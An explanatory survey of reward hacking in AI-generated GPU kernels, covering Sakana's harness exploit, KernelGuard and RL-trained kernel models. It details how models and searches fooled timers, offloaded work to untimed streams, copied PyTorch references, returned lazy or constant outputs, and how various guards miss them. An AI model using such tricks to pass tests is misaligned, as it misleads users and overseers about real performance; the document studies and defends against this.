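In a statement issued by 24 February, Sakana confirmed the memory fault and added that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company said it had strengthened the harness against many such loopholes and would revise the paper, and wrote, "We deeply apologize for our oversight to our readers." David Ha, Sakana's chief executive, said that preliminary results put the real gain "closer to the 10% to 100% level", or a speedup of 1.1 to 2 times, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, a summary of a Nikkei Asia report.

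The revised report credits @main_horse and says that the fault affected a small percentage of cases. Those cases seem to have included the largest speedups. In the revised report, the best speedup for instance normalisation drops from 381 to 4.13, and the best for lower-triangular multiplication drops from 147 to about 4.5, though other changes between the two versions may explain some of the difference. The median was a better guide than the figures in the announcement because a few extreme values barely affect it.

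The fault could also have affected later models, because Lange and colleagues offered the collection as training data. The harness marked 17,481 of the 30,615 kernels as correct, and models trained on the collection would have learned to treat any kernel that wrongly passed as a good answer.

Some large speedups remained after the harness was repaired. The revised report still gives speedups of about 57x for multiplying by a diagonal matrix and about 84x for each of two sequences of operations that start with a three-dimensional convolution. Lange and colleagues wrote that they had checked their top kernels for accuracy over a range of inputs. They had also used the KernelBench tasks unfiltered, to keep the comparison with earlier results simple. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Sakana's researchers later judged the tasks behind all three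 speedups to be defective.

### Guarding a live competition

Sakana could repair its harness and rerun the search, but a public competition has to judge submissions as they arrive. *KernelBot* is an open-source platform for GPU programming competitions, open to both people and coding agents. Its evaluation code is public, so entrants can prepare properly but can also study its weaknesses. In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues found submissions that manipulated the timer and others with physically impossible scores.

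KernelGuard is a layer of extra checks. It first applies expert-written rules that detect known tricks in a program's source code without running it. It also rejects running times shorter than the hardware allows. A language model with access to tools then examines submissions for faults that the rules don't cover, and its high-confidence findings become new rules. Rules take less compute than the model, people can inspect them, and the model doesn't have to find the same trick twice. The rules are also available as a separate package, *KernelGuard*, which can scan single programs or stored collections of submissions.

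Over 32 days and three competitions for AMD chips, hacked submissions fell from 3.45% (4,889 of 141,800) before KernelGuard to 0.37% (152 of 40,998) afterwards. This is a large drop in real use, among entrants who had a reason to look for gaps. But the comparison has no control group, and entrants may have changed their behaviour for other reasons. The count also includes only recognised hacks, so the true rate after the change could be higher than 0.37% if new tricks got past all the layers.

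### Tasks with almost nothing to compute

A perfect harness can still reward an empty kernel if the task has a trivial answer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed KernelBench in early 2025 and removed 43 of its 250 tasks. According to the Scaling Intelligence Lab, METR's filters looked for:

- outputs no larger than about 0.01, where rounding errors can hide real ones
- outputs whose variance barely changed from one random seed to another
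- outputs that were uniform along a whole axis
- formulas that reduce to a constant, such as the mean of a softmax
- recurrent networks that carried their internal state over from one call to the next.

A softmax turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1:

softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)).

The outputs of a softmax over 10,000 numbers average 0.0001. If the inputs come from a standard normal distribution, even the largest output is very unlikely to reach 0.01, so a harness that tolerates errors of 0.01 will pass a kernel that returns only zeros. The mean of a softmax is even easier to match without doing the computation, since it equals 1/n for any n inputs. With the recurrent networks, by contrast, a correct kernel can fail the comparison if the reference keeps its state between calls, because the reference's output then depends on how often it has already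 run.

Most of these filters need only the reference, so a benchmark's designer can run it with several seeds and check the outputs before any model attempts the task. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in the later Sakana paper, did this for the 200 tasks in Levels 1 and 2. They excluded a task if all its outputs lay between −0.01 and 0.01, if the outputs varied by less than 0.01 when the inputs or the model's starting weights changed, or if the outputs were too uniform along an axis. They also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to identify tasks whose reference was inefficient or did redundant work.

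One excluded task applies a three-dimensional transposed convolution, takes the mean over all channels, adds a bias, and then applies a softmax over the channels, a tanh and a scaling factor. The mean leaves only one channel, and the softmax of a single number z is exp(z) / exp(z), which is always 1. The output is therefore tanh(1), about 0.76, times the scaling factor, whatever the input. Sakana's search produced a kernel that hardcoded the 1 and ran 123.6 times as fast as the reference. The kernel's source code still contains the convolution loops, but nothing uses their result. A compiler can delete such loops, and the size of the speedup suggests that it did.

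Checking accuracy over a range of inputs, as Sakana's team did in February, wouldn't expose this kernel, because the constant is the right answer for every input. Its held-out gap would be zero. But nobody needs a fast way to compute a known constant, and the 123.6x speedup is no evidence that the model can speed up a convolution whose result matters.

Another task on the list looks similar but carries more risk for a user. It applies a convolution and group normalisation, then averages the result. Group normalisation shifts each group of channels to a mean of zero, multiplies each channel by a weight and adds a bias. In a newly created network the weights are all 1 and the biases all 0, so the final mean is zero for any input. Once training changes the weights and biases, the result depends on the input. A kernel that always returned zero would therefore pass the benchmark but give wrong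 answers in a trained network. The system in Sakana's February report scored about 84 on this task, but a check with untrained weights couldn't have shown whether its kernel did the full computation.

### Wasteful references

The diagonal-matrix task is also on the list, but because its reference does unnecessary arithmetic. For two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, the reference performs about 69 billion multiplications, while scaling the rows takes only about 17 million. Skipping the zeros in this way gave a 13-fold speedup in the original KernelBench study, and the kernel from the later Sakana paper, which uses the same shortcut, ran 51 times as fast as the reference. The gain was smaller than the difference in arithmetic because the kernel still has to move the matrix through memory.

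Unlike the softmax kernel, this one computes its output from its inputs, and anyone running the wasteful code would benefit from it. But its speedup of 51 depends mostly on how slow the reference was. A programmer could scale the rows in one line of PyTorch. If that line ran 40 times as fast as the original reference, the kernel's speedup over it would be about 1.3.

Benchmark maintainers disagree about what to do with such tasks. Lange and colleagues exclude them because the speedups don't show skill at writing kernels. The Scaling Intelligence Lab kept some tasks with redundant operations that METR had flagged, saying that they reflect real use or test unusual cases. Both choices are reasonable for different purposes. A company that wants its existing code to run faster should count the removal of wasted work. A comparison of two models' skill at writing kernels should give little weight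 to a task where noticing the waste speeds up the code more than all other improvements combined.

Lange and colleagues ran their improved search on all 200 tasks of Levels 1 and 2 and got an average speedup of 3.13, well above what Baronio and colleagues had reported for their trained model. When Lange and colleagues looked more closely, they found that most of the gains came from exploiting weaknesses in the benchmark. Without the compromised tasks, the average speedup fell to 1.49.

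A few kernels can strongly affect such an average. If 3.13 is a plain mean over the 200 tasks, the softmax kernel alone added about 0.6 to it and the diagonal-matrix kernel about 0.26.

The drop to 1.49 also isn't a measure of the amount of cheating, because some of the excluded speedup was probably useful. The list of compromised tasks has almost 90 entries, and most are there only because Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the reference inefficient. These include multiplication by triangular matrices, where skipping the zeros is a real improvement, and a matrix multiplication followed by an addition and a ReLU, a very common pattern in neural networks. The 1.49 figure is better read as an estimate of how much the search gains on tasks without an obvious shortcut.

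The Scaling Intelligence Lab replaced a task only when it could find no way to repair it. In Level 1 it replaced two, a product over a dimension and a loss based on cosine similarity, and corrected others whose outputs had collapsed to nearly zero. In Level 2 it reordered steps that cancelled each other out, such as a softmax placed after a global mean, which outputs only ones. In Level 3, recurrent networks now take their internal state as an input and return it as an output, so nothing carries over between calls. Repairs keep operations in the benchmark that filtering would remove. However, repairs also make scores from the two versions hard to compare, since the repaired tasks require different computations on different sizes.

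### One shape and one kind of data

The diagonal-matrix kernel has another fault, which KernelBench missed because it checks each task at a single size. In the source code that Lange and colleagues print, the threads cover the output in blocks of 8 rows by 128 columns, and threads beyond the edge still write to memory. With 4,096 columns, the blocks fit exactly. With 4,000, the last block extends 96 columns too far, and its extra threads write zeros at the start of the next row, where they can replace correct values. In the last row, they write past the end of the array.

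Very large inputs can cause a different failure. *KernelArmor* (2026) describes a tool that tries to prove that a CUDA kernel never reads or writes outside its memory and that its threads don't interfere with each other. The tool rejected a kernel for matrix multiplication, group normalisation and clipping that had passed its tests with a 6.4x speedup. The kernel multiplies the batch size by the number of groups and stores the product as a signed integer. At a batch size of 2^27, about 134 million, the product no longer fits. With 16 groups, for example, it would be 2^31, one more than the largest signed 32-bit integer. The input would contain at least 2.1 billion numbers, or 8.6 gigabytes in 32-bit format. Most users will never run that size, but one who did could get wrong results without any warning.

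In the same study, Claude Opus 4.8 improved kernels over eight rounds, keeping the fastest one that passed the tests. Only 12 of 77 such runs ended with a kernel that *KernelArmor* could verify, nearly all of them for the simple functions ReLU and GELU. Passing the tests didn't establish that the other 65 kernels were safe, though they may still be, since a tool can fail to prove that a safe program is safe.

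The values of the test inputs matter as well as their number. KernelBench draws its inputs from a standard normal distribution by default, so almost all of them lie between −4 and 4. A kernel that computes a softmax by taking the exponential of each input directly passes every test with such inputs. But exp(89) is too large to represent in 32-bit arithmetic, so an input of 89 makes the result meaningless. Subtracting the largest input from every input first prevents this, because it keeps every exponential at or below 1 and leaves the softmax unchanged. The kernel that skips this step does less work. Version 0.1 of KernelBench includes other input distributions, but they are off by default.

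Lange and colleagues built the benchmark robust-kbench to widen these conditions. Its tasks come from complete applications, such as a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the image classifier ResNet-18 and the language model Llama. The harness tests a kernel's correctness on several input configurations and sets of starting weights. Some tasks also cover the backward pass, a calculation needed for training.

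In each round of the search, language models wrote eight kernels, and other language models read the code and predicted which were faulty. Only the four most promising kernels were then run on the GPU. The predictions were right 82% of the time for compilation errors, 80% for memory errors and 73% for numerical errors, each on a set of only 30 kernels. For forward passes, the screening raised the share of valid kernels among those tested on the GPU from 55–70% to 80–85%. It saves GPU time, but kernels still have to pass the real tests.

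The best forward kernels on robust-kbench ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch, far below the speedups of 50 to 120 times on the compromised tasks. The harness checked correctness on several configurations, but the search optimised speed on only one. Lange and colleagues timed some of the fastest kernels on shapes that the search had not used. The kernel for a ResNet block kept its advantage, but those for layer normalisation and for a linear layer with ReLU lost some of theirs, so testing correctness on many shapes evidently doesn't make a kernel fast on them.

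Stricter testing can also change whether models beat PyTorch at all. KernelBench-Verified tests kernels on four hidden input distributions and compares them with a stronger PyTorch reference, which uses TF32, a reduced-precision format that makes matrix multiplication faster on Nvidia chips. Diario TI's *La IA escribe kernels para GPU* reports that the best of seven models fell from a geometric mean speedup of 1.43 to 0.88, which is slower than the reference. Because both the inputs and the reference changed, these two figures don't show how much of the fall came from each. The models also wrote each kernel in a single turn, with the best of five samples counting, so agents that can revise their code might do better. Of the best model's correct kernels, 28% also increased peak memory use, which speedup doesn't measure.

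### Faster than the hardware allows

Some false speedups are so large that arithmetic can rule them out. A chip can perform only so many operations per second and move only so many bytes per second, so the shortest possible running time is the larger of

operations / peak operations per second, and bytes moved / memory bandwidth.

The Scaling Intelligence Lab calculates the minimum time an H100 needs to multiply two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in BF16, a 16-bit format. The multiplication takes 2 × 4,096³ operations, or about 137 billion. At the chip's BF16 peak of about 990 trillion operations per second, that takes about 0.138 ms. The chip also has to read two matrices and write one, about 100 million bytes in total, which takes about 0.03 ms at 3.35 trillion bytes per second. The memory transfers can overlap with the arithmetic, so the minimum is 0.138 ms. If a kernel's measured time is lower,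 it either didn't do the multiplication or didn't do it while the timer was running.

This check doesn't require knowing which exploit a kernel used, so it can catch an empty kernel, a stored answer or work on another stream. However, passing it doesn't prove that the measured time is correct. If a multiplication takes 0.25 ms and a faulty timer records 0.15 ms, the kernel still passes with its speedup inflated by two thirds. The calculation assumes perfect use of the chip, which good kernels rarely approach, so the lab recommends looking closely at any kernel that comes near the limit.

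Calculating a kernel's minimum time also requires deciding which operations are necessary. Suppose the first matrix is diagonal, but a designer calculates the minimum from the reference code, which runs the full multiplication. The result is again 0.138 ms. A kernel that just scales the rows of the second matrix has to read one matrix and write one, which takes at least 0.02 ms, so it could legitimately run several times faster than the calculated minimum. The designer would have to base the minimum on the result users need instead. For the softmax task, that would be the time it takes to write a constant. A time below the calculated minimum therefore shows that a kernel skipped some of the expected work, but someone has to read the code to find out whether that work was needed.

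## What reinforcement learning on kernel speed produces

Sakana's search exploited a faulty harness without changing the model. When developers train a model on kernel speed, each update that rewards a shortcut also makes the model more likely to use it on other tasks. Six training systems from 2025 and 2026 show which shortcuts appear, how well the guards against them work, and how much real speedup remains without them.

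### A reward with no upper limit

The usual reward is zero for a kernel that fails to compile or pass the tests, and grows with speedup for a correct one. The reward that Baronio and colleagues used has this form:

S = 0.3 × 1{correct} + (T_baseline / T_kernel) × 1{correct},

where 1{correct} is 1 for a correct kernel and 0 otherwise, and the ratio of times is the speedup. They found the 0.3 by trial. With a weight of 1, the model concentrated on correctness and explored fast kernels less. With a weight of 0, the reward also stopped rising. When they tried rewarding partial progress, such as code that compiles, the model wrote kernels that compiled but weren't necessarily correct.

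A pass-or-fail reward stops having any effect once every kernel in a group passes. A speed bonus usually still has an effect, because one kernel is nearly always faster than the rest and the update makes the model more likely to produce it.

The bonus also makes training favor exploits much more strongly. Suppose a group of 16 contains three wrong kernels, twelve correct ones that match the reference's speed, and one that fools the timer into recording a speedup of 18. A pass-or-fail reward gives all thirteen passing kernels an advantage of +0.48. The formula above gives the exploit +3.85 and the twelve correct kernels −0.19, so training makes the correct kernels less likely.

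### Handing the work back to PyTorch

Baronio and colleagues trained their model, Kevin, on 180 KernelBench tasks. In the final version, the model had four turns to improve each kernel and received test results after each one. Each turn's reward was its own score plus a discounted share of later scores, so a slow kernel that led to a fast one still got credit.

In early runs with a model of 7 billion parameters, many programs contained no working kernel of their own. Some copied the PyTorch reference, which is always correct and has a speedup of about 1. Some wrapped a broken kernel in a try-except statement, Python's error-handling construct, so that PyTorch's version ran when the kernel failed. Others inherited everything from the reference and added nothing. Each of these programs could receive a reward of about 1.3.

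A weak model is especially prone to learning to copy the reference. If 15 of 16 kernels fail and the other is a copy, the copy's advantage is √15, or about 3.9, the highest value possible in a group of that size. Baronio and colleagues therefore switched to QwQ-32B, which could write enough correct kernels to compete with the copies. It still took shortcuts on Level 2, where it wrote kernels for quick steps such as ReLU and left the time-consuming convolution to PyTorch.

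Their main guard was a list of banned strings. A program scored zero if it used PyTorch's neural-network functions or contained "try", "except", or "pass" (the empty statement that filled the body of the inherited class). They also made the harness run the new kernel before the reference, so that the kernel couldn't reuse an answer left in memory. Checking for banned strings takes little compute, but it catches only what is on the list. For example, a search for the names of PyTorch's neural-network modules would miss torch.matmul, which multiplies matrices but belongs to the main library.

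Baronio and colleagues say that hacking was frequent in their early runs but give no rate. They tested the final model on 100 tasks that were not used in training. It wrote at least one correct kernel for 82% of them and had a mean speedup of 1.10, compared with 56% and 0.53 for QwQ-32B. These figures use the best of 128 kernels per task, from 16 attempts of eight turns each, and a task without a correct kernel counts as a speedup of 0. The average attempt had a speedup of only 0.40.

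Of the 100 test tasks, 80 combined KernelBench's operations in new ways and 20 came from KernelBench itself. The result is good evidence that the training carried over to new tasks of the same kind. But each task had one fixed size, and Baronio and colleagues say their speedups are accurate only for those sizes on their H200 GPUs.

### A false speedup of 18

*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewarded correct kernels only for their speedup. Each prompt included two earlier kernels with their scores, and the model had to explain which was faster and why before writing its own. Because high-scoring kernels were more likely to appear in later prompts, an exploit could spread through these examples as well as through updates to the model's weights.

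In the first version of the training, 82 of the 250 kernels (32.8%) ran their work on extra GPU streams that the timer didn't measure. The measured overall speedup was 18x, although the computation was no faster. Other programs reduced the batch size or changed other task parameters. Some stored results by memory address and returned an old result when an address was reused, and the old result was occasionally close enough to pass the correctness check. GitHub users found another trick, in which the program returns an object that looks like the answer but does the multiplication only when the correctness check reads it, after the timer has stopped.

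Instructions in the prompt weren't enough to stop this, so Li and colleagues changed the harness. The timer now waits for every stream, and the output must be an ordinary tensor that already occupies memory. When a kernel's reward jumps, a second model checks its code for exploits. This model is also shown the three most similar cases from a database of past hacks, and the developers add each new hack they detect to the database.

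Any speedup above 3x also had to be reproduced to within 10% on a second GPU of the same type. This catches faulty timings but not exploits, because a kernel that keeps its work from being timed will do so on any GPU.

Li and colleagues also smooth the rewards by subtracting the mean, dividing by the standard deviation and clipping the result to ±1.5. In the group of 16 above, clipping would lower the exploit's reward from 3.85 to 1.5. However, they then normalise the rewards again within each group, as GRPO does, which would bring the exploit's reward back up to about 3.7 in this example, so smoothing may have less effect than it appears to.

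With these changes, the mean speedup over all 250 KernelBench tasks was 3.12 and the median was 1.42. The mean depends heavily on a few kernels. The fastest kernel has a speedup of 120, which adds 0.48 to the mean. The kernel for the diagonal-matrix task has a speedup of 64, which adds another 0.26, but most of that speedup comes from the task's inefficient reference implementation.

*CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 250 tasks were also the training tasks. The figures therefore show how well the system optimised these tasks, but are weak evidence of how the model would do on new ones. Li and colleagues checked correctness on 1,000 random inputs instead of KernelBench's five, but kept each task's sizes the same. They also reran the kernels on four other types of GPU, where the median speedup was between 1.18 and 1.34. So some of the gain was specific to the A100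 chip used in training, but most kernels were still faster than the reference on other GPUs.

### Correctness with and without a stricter check

Triton kernels are marked in the source code, so a simple rule can check that a program contains one. A program can pass this check with a dummy kernel that copies data while PyTorch does the real computation. *TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore added a two-part verifier. Rules check that the program calls its Triton kernel and doesn't rely on PyTorch's modules, and a language model judges whether the kernel does what the task asks. A program that fails either part gets no reward.

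They also split the reward between the plan, which the model writes first, and the code. The reward for the plan is the speedup, capped at 2. The reward for the code depends only on correctness, so that a faithful implementation of a slow plan isn't penalized for the plan's slowness. With this split, the model solved 78% of Level 1 tasks. Single rewards that mixed correctness and speed in various proportions gave between 65% and 75%, and the lowest figure came from rewarding speed alone.

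Woo and colleagues scored several models with and without the verifier. The table gives the percentage of tasks for which at least one of ten programs counted as correct. Another group had earlier trained AutoTriton on correctness with the simple marker rule. The TritonRL models were trained first on examples written by a larger model, either DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-OSS, and then with reinforcement learning (RL).

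| Model | Level 1, with verifier | Level 1, without | Level 2, with verifier | Level 2, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTriton | 57 | 87 | 1 | 94 |
| Claude 3.7 | 63 | 73 | 14 | 65 |
| TritonRL (DeepSeek-R1), before RL | 54 | 60 | 13 | 67 |
| TritonRL (DeepSeek-R1), after RL | 78 | 81 | 23 | 77 |
| TritonRL (GPT-OSS), before RL | 64 | 73 | 13 | 25 |
| TritonRL (GPT-OSS), after RL | 76 | 78 | 23 | 30 |

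The difference between each pair of columns is the share of tasks that a model solved only with programs the verifier rejects. For AutoTriton on Level 2, this share is nearly all of them. Some of the difference comes from training on a weak check, since AutoTriton and another specialised model wrote more dummy kernels than the models they started from. But Claude 3.7, a general-purpose model, has a difference of 51 points on Level 2, so models also hand work to PyTorch without such training.

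Woo and colleagues conclude that their model learned to write code without shortcuts. The Level 1 figures support this, but the Level 2 figures don't. The model that learned from DeepSeek-R1 had a difference of 54 points on Level 2 both before and after reinforcement learning. The training used only single operations, like those in Level 1, so the verifier never penalised shortcuts on fused tasks. The model that learned from GPT-OSS had a much smaller difference from the start, which suggests that the teacher's examples mattered more on Level 2 than the verifier did.

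The same verifier gave the reward and the final score, so any hack it misses counts as a success in both.

Woo and colleagues also tested five other input shapes for each KernelBench task. On Level 1, the DeepSeek-R1 version solved 75% of these tasks in ten tries, close to its 78% on the original shapes. But they seem to treat each shape as a separate task with its own kernel. If so, the result shows that the model can write correct kernels for other shapes, but not that one kernel works on all of them. The mean speedup on the original tasks was 1.10 on Level 1 and 0.32 on Level 2, counting unsolved tasks as 0.

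### Lazy optimisation

A kernel can be genuine and correct yet barely speed up the program. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls this lazy optimisation. In one example, the model wrote a Triton kernel for a simple sum and left everything else to PyTorch. The kernel accounted for 0.014% of the program's GPU time. If the original sum took a similar share, even an infinitely fast kernel would speed up the program by only about 0.014%.

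Liu and colleagues noticed the problem by comparing two measures during training. The share of kernels that were correct and at least as fast as the reference kept rising, but the share with a speedup of at least 1.2 levelled off after about 100 steps. A program that barely differs from the reference has a speedup of about 1, so timing noise alone can make it appear at least as fast.

The reward explains why training would produce this. At that stage, a correct kernel earned 1 plus its speedup, which Liu and colleagues capped at 3. A lazy kernel with a speedup of 1 earns a safe 2. An ambitious kernel that fuses several operations might earn 2.5 with a speedup of 1.5, but it earns nothing if it contains a mistake. The ambitious kernel therefore has the higher expected reward only if it is correct more than 80% of the time.

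They first suspected unstable training. Correcting for small differences between the software that generates programs and the software that updates the model made training smoother, but it didn't raise the share of kernels with a speedup of 1.2. They then added a third term to the reward, the share of GPU time spent in the model's own kernels:

R = C + C × min(speedup, 3) + C × (T_generated / T_total),

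where C is 1 for a correct kernel and 0 otherwise. In another of their examples, a program that fused most of its operations spent 86% of its GPU time in generated kernels. If the ambitious kernel above had the same share, it would earn about 3.36, and trying it would pay off from a success rate of about 60%. They also discarded training samples with a share below 0.3. Together these changes raised the share of kernels that reached 1.2 substantially, which supports the view that the reward was the main cause.

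The training environment, KernelGYM, also guards against kernels that never run. One hacked program defined a kernel for layer normalisation but never called it, and skipped the real computation in PyTorch's training mode, which is the default. KernelGYM records which Triton kernels launch, in both training and evaluation mode, and rejects any program that launches none. With this check, hacks on Level 2 fell from about 20% of programs at the start of training to about 3%. On Level 1, the final rate was 1.7%, compared with about 10% for AutoTriton. Without the check, training stopped improving after about 50 steps.

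Hacking rates from different groups aren't comparable, because the groups define a hack differently. Woo and colleagues found a correct AutoTriton kernel for only 1% of Level 2 tasks, while Liu and colleagues report that 30.6% of AutoTriton's kernels on the same level were both correct and at least as fast as the reference. The results probably differ because Liu's KernelGYM accepts a program in which PyTorch does most of the computation, as long as at least one Triton kernel runs, and Woo's verifier rejects it.

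In the final tests on Level 2, 25.6% of the kernels from the larger, 14-billion-parameter model were at least 1.2 times as fast as uncompiled PyTorch, but only 1.9% were at least 1.2 times as fast as compiled PyTorch. Further rounds of revision raised the first figure to 31.6%. The training tasks came from a separate collection, but the tests used KernelBench's fixed input sizes, so these results are evidence about new tasks at only one size each.

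### Six ways to avoid writing the kernel

The company Makora trained GPT-5 to write Triton kernels. In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026) describe six types of hack they observed. They guard against hacks with a static check, followed by a judge. The static check starts from the program's main class, follows every name the code refers to, and requires that at least one kernel be reachable this way. The judge is GPT-5, with a prompt that lists the known hacks and a category for unknown ones.

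The table compares the static check with KernelGYM's execution check. The last two columns are deduced from how the checks work, assuming the program uses only the trick in question.

| Type | What the program does | Static check | Execution check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Calls PyTorch's operator and has no kernel of its own | Catches it | Catches it |
| Forgotten kernel | Defines a kernel but never calls it | Catches it | Catches it |
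| Ghost optimisation | Puts the kernel in a branch that never runs | Misses it | Catches it |
| Identity kernel | Lets PyTorch compute the answer, then copies it with a kernel | Misses it | Misses it |
| No-op kernel | Uses kernels to add zeros or multiply by ones | Misses it | Misses it |
| Unused output | Runs a kernel and ignores its result | Misses it | Misses it |

In the last three types, a kernel runs, so a guard has to check whether its result matters. Makora leaves this to the judge, which, like the model in training, is a version of GPT-5, so the two may share some blind spots. Liu's measure of GPU time would also help with identity and no-op kernels, which usually take little time, but it could reward a slow kernel whose result is unused.

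The reward for a correct kernel is

σ(1 + speedup − 1.8), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

where the reference is PyTorch's compiled mode. This function levels off as the speedup grows, so the reward never exceeds 1. A correct kernel that matches compiled PyTorch earns 0.55. Doubling its speed adds only 0.22, so the reward favours correctness over speed.

The results follow the same pattern. With a single attempt per problem, correctness rose from 43.7% to 77.0%, while the geometric mean speedup over compiled PyTorch rose only from 0.73 to 0.81, so the kernels were still slower on average. The share that beat compiled PyTorch rose from 14.8% to 21.8%. Tehrani and colleagues attribute the small speed gain partly to the reward and partly to the newly solved problems, which are harder to speed up.

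Makora took its training problems from public code and removed those that closely resembled KernelBench. It tested on an extended KernelBench of 264 problems, excluding tasks with trivial answers, so the rise in correctness is good evidence of skill on new problems. However, Makora measured correctness only at the benchmark's own input sizes. Its "shape diversification" step gave the training problems more realistic sizes but didn't test finished kernels on other sizes. Makora also reports a speedup of 2.12 with 97.4% of problems solved, but this result comes from a separate system that searches through many kernels per problem, so it doesn't measure what the training achieved.

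### Rewards with a ceiling

Dai and colleagues went further and rewarded kernels for passing fixed speed thresholds rather than for the size of the speedup. Their agent writes CUDA kernels with ordinary programming tools and can test and revise its work for up to 200 turns. A wrong kernel scores −1. A correct kernel scores 1, or 2 if it is more than 5% faster than uncompiled PyTorch, or 3 if it also beats compiled PyTorch by more than 5%.

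The next table shows the reward for a correct kernel at different speedups under five of the reward schemes. Makora measures speedup against compiled PyTorch, and the CUDA Agent row assumes the same speedup over both modes. The Dr. Kernel row leaves out the bonus for GPU time.

| System | Speedup 1 | Speedup 2 | Speedup 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin | 1.3 | 2.3 | 10.3 |
| TritonRL (plan) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
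| Dr. Kernel | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Makora's GPT-5 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| CUDA Agent | 1 | 3 | 3 |

A program that makes the timer wrongly record a speedup of 10 gets a large extra reward under the first scheme and little or no extra reward under the others. The ceilings don't stop copies of the reference from earning the amounts in the first column, so each of these systems also checks whether a program contains or uses a kernel of its own.

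Dai and colleagues compared their ranked reward with one equal to the raw speedup. With the raw speedup, 60.4% of the final kernels were faster than compiled PyTorch, with a geometric mean speedup of 1.25. With the ranked reward, the figures were 96.8% and 2.11. The model thus wrote faster kernels when gains beyond 5% earned no extra reward. They argue that tasks differ greatly in how much they can be sped up, so a raw speedup reward favours easy tasks and outliers. The ranked reward gives the same credit for a small gain on a hard task as for a large gain on an easy one. This is one comparison on one model, but it suggests that a reward that keeps rising with speedup isn't necessary for producing fast kernels.

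Their guards mostly restrict what the agent can do. File permissions stop it from changing the test and timing scripts, the harness blocks calls to PyTorch's own functions while the kernel runs, and the agent has no web access. Dai and colleagues also removed training tasks whose outputs were constant or barely changed with the input, so the model couldn't earn a reward by returning a constant.

The 96.8% covers all 250 KernelBench tasks and counts the fastest correct kernel from each run. The detailed results give 97%, 100% and 90% for levels 1, 2 and 3, while the abstract gives 100%, 100% and 92%. The geometric mean is less sensitive to extreme values than Li's plain average, since a single 120-fold speedup among 250 kernels raises the geometric mean by only about 2%.

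Dai and colleagues removed training tasks that were too similar to KernelBench, so their figures are better evidence than Li and colleagues' of performance on new tasks. They used KernelBench's own correctness check, with one input size per task. The result therefore supports the claim that the agent can beat compiled PyTorch when it is given the input size in advance and can tune for it. A user whose input sizes vary would need to time the same kernels on sizes the agent never measured.

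## Kernels tested on sizes and data they were not tuned on

Anyone whose inputs vary needs to know how a kernel runs on sizes and data it wasn't tuned for. Three experiments from 2026 measured this. In all three, a search or a coding agent optimised the kernels while the model's weights stayed fixed, so the results show how optimising against visible tests affects kernels even without training.

### One held-out configuration per task

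Gallego's experiment, the source of several earlier examples, covers 22 tasks. Ten are scientific computations, such as Fourier transforms and molecular dynamics, from a benchmark that *Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026) had described a few months earlier. The other twelve are cryptographic. Each task starts with a simple working kernel and has three visible configurations and one held-out configuration. The held-out one may differ in size, kind of arithmetic or data distribution.

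Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 worked on the tasks separately. In each round, the model received the task description, the best kernel so far and the results of its last attempt, and wrote a new kernel. The harness measured what fraction of the chip's maximum speed the new kernel reached on each of the three visible configurations. The kernel's score was the geometric mean of these fractions, or zero if any answer was wrong, and the search kept the kernel only if it beat the best score so far. Most tasks ran for 10 to 15 rounds. The harness first ran the final kernel on the held-out configuration after the last round.

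Under a geometric mean, one configuration can produce a win by itself. If a kernel becomes twice as fast on the smallest size and stays the same speed on the other two, its score rises by a factor of 1.26, the cube root of 2.

Of 65 completed searches, 53 ended in a win, which Gallego defines as a visible score at least 1.05 times that of the starting kernel. On the held-out configuration, 37 of these winners were also correct and at least 1.05 times as fast, while the other 16 (30%) did not transfer.

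That cut-off groups very different kernels together. Opus 4.7's kernel for LogUp, a cryptographic proof about table lookups, counts as a transfer even though its speedup fell from 44.0 to 4.80. Gemini's kernel for the encryption scheme Kyber also counts, and its speedup rose from 1.96 to 3.96.

On ten tasks, some models' wins transferred and others' did not. The winning kernel with the highest visible score transferred on six of these tasks, compared with an average of 5.5 for a winner chosen at random. Ten tasks is a small sample, but among winning kernels, the visible score barely predicted whether the gain would transfer.

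### Why the wins failed to transfer

Gallego used a language model, Claude Fable 5, to assign a cause to every failed win based on its code, prompts and timings, and then reviewed the results. The table lists the causes, with plainer names in place of Gallego's letter grades.

| Cause | Wins | Example | Visible speedup | Held-out speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected path | 9 | Fourier transform, GPT-5.5 | 2.95 | 0.23 |
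| Broken path | 2 | LogUp, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.5 | wrong answer |
| Fitted statistics | 3 | Bucket sorting, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.87 | 1.02 |
| No room to improve | 2 | Goldilocks transform, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.40 | 1.01 |
| Leaked test | 4 | Keccak hash, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.4 | 15.7 |

The four "leaked test" kernels passed on the held-out configuration, so they are among the 37 transfers and not the 16 failures.

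Some kernels are fast on the measured configurations and correct but slow elsewhere. GPT-5.5's Fourier transform has hand-written routines for the three visible sizes, cubes with sides of 32, 64 and 128. For any other size it uses the textbook formula, which computes each output along a line of N numbers as a sum of N terms. A fast Fourier transform needs only about log₂ N steps per output. At the held-out size of 256, the textbook formula takes 256 steps per output instead of about 8, or roughly 32 times as much arithmetic, and the kernel ran at less than a quarter of the starting kernel's speed.

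In a broken path, the untested code gives wrong answers. One task runs Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method of drawing random samples from a distribution in several dimensions. Opus 4.7 wrote a kernel with separate versions for the visible cases of 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, and sent every other size to the 32-dimension version. The kernel was 10.6 times as fast as the starting kernel on the visible cases. The held-out case had 24 dimensions, so the kernel processed 32 entries where the data had 24 and, without any warning, produced samples whose covariance was about ten standard deviations off.

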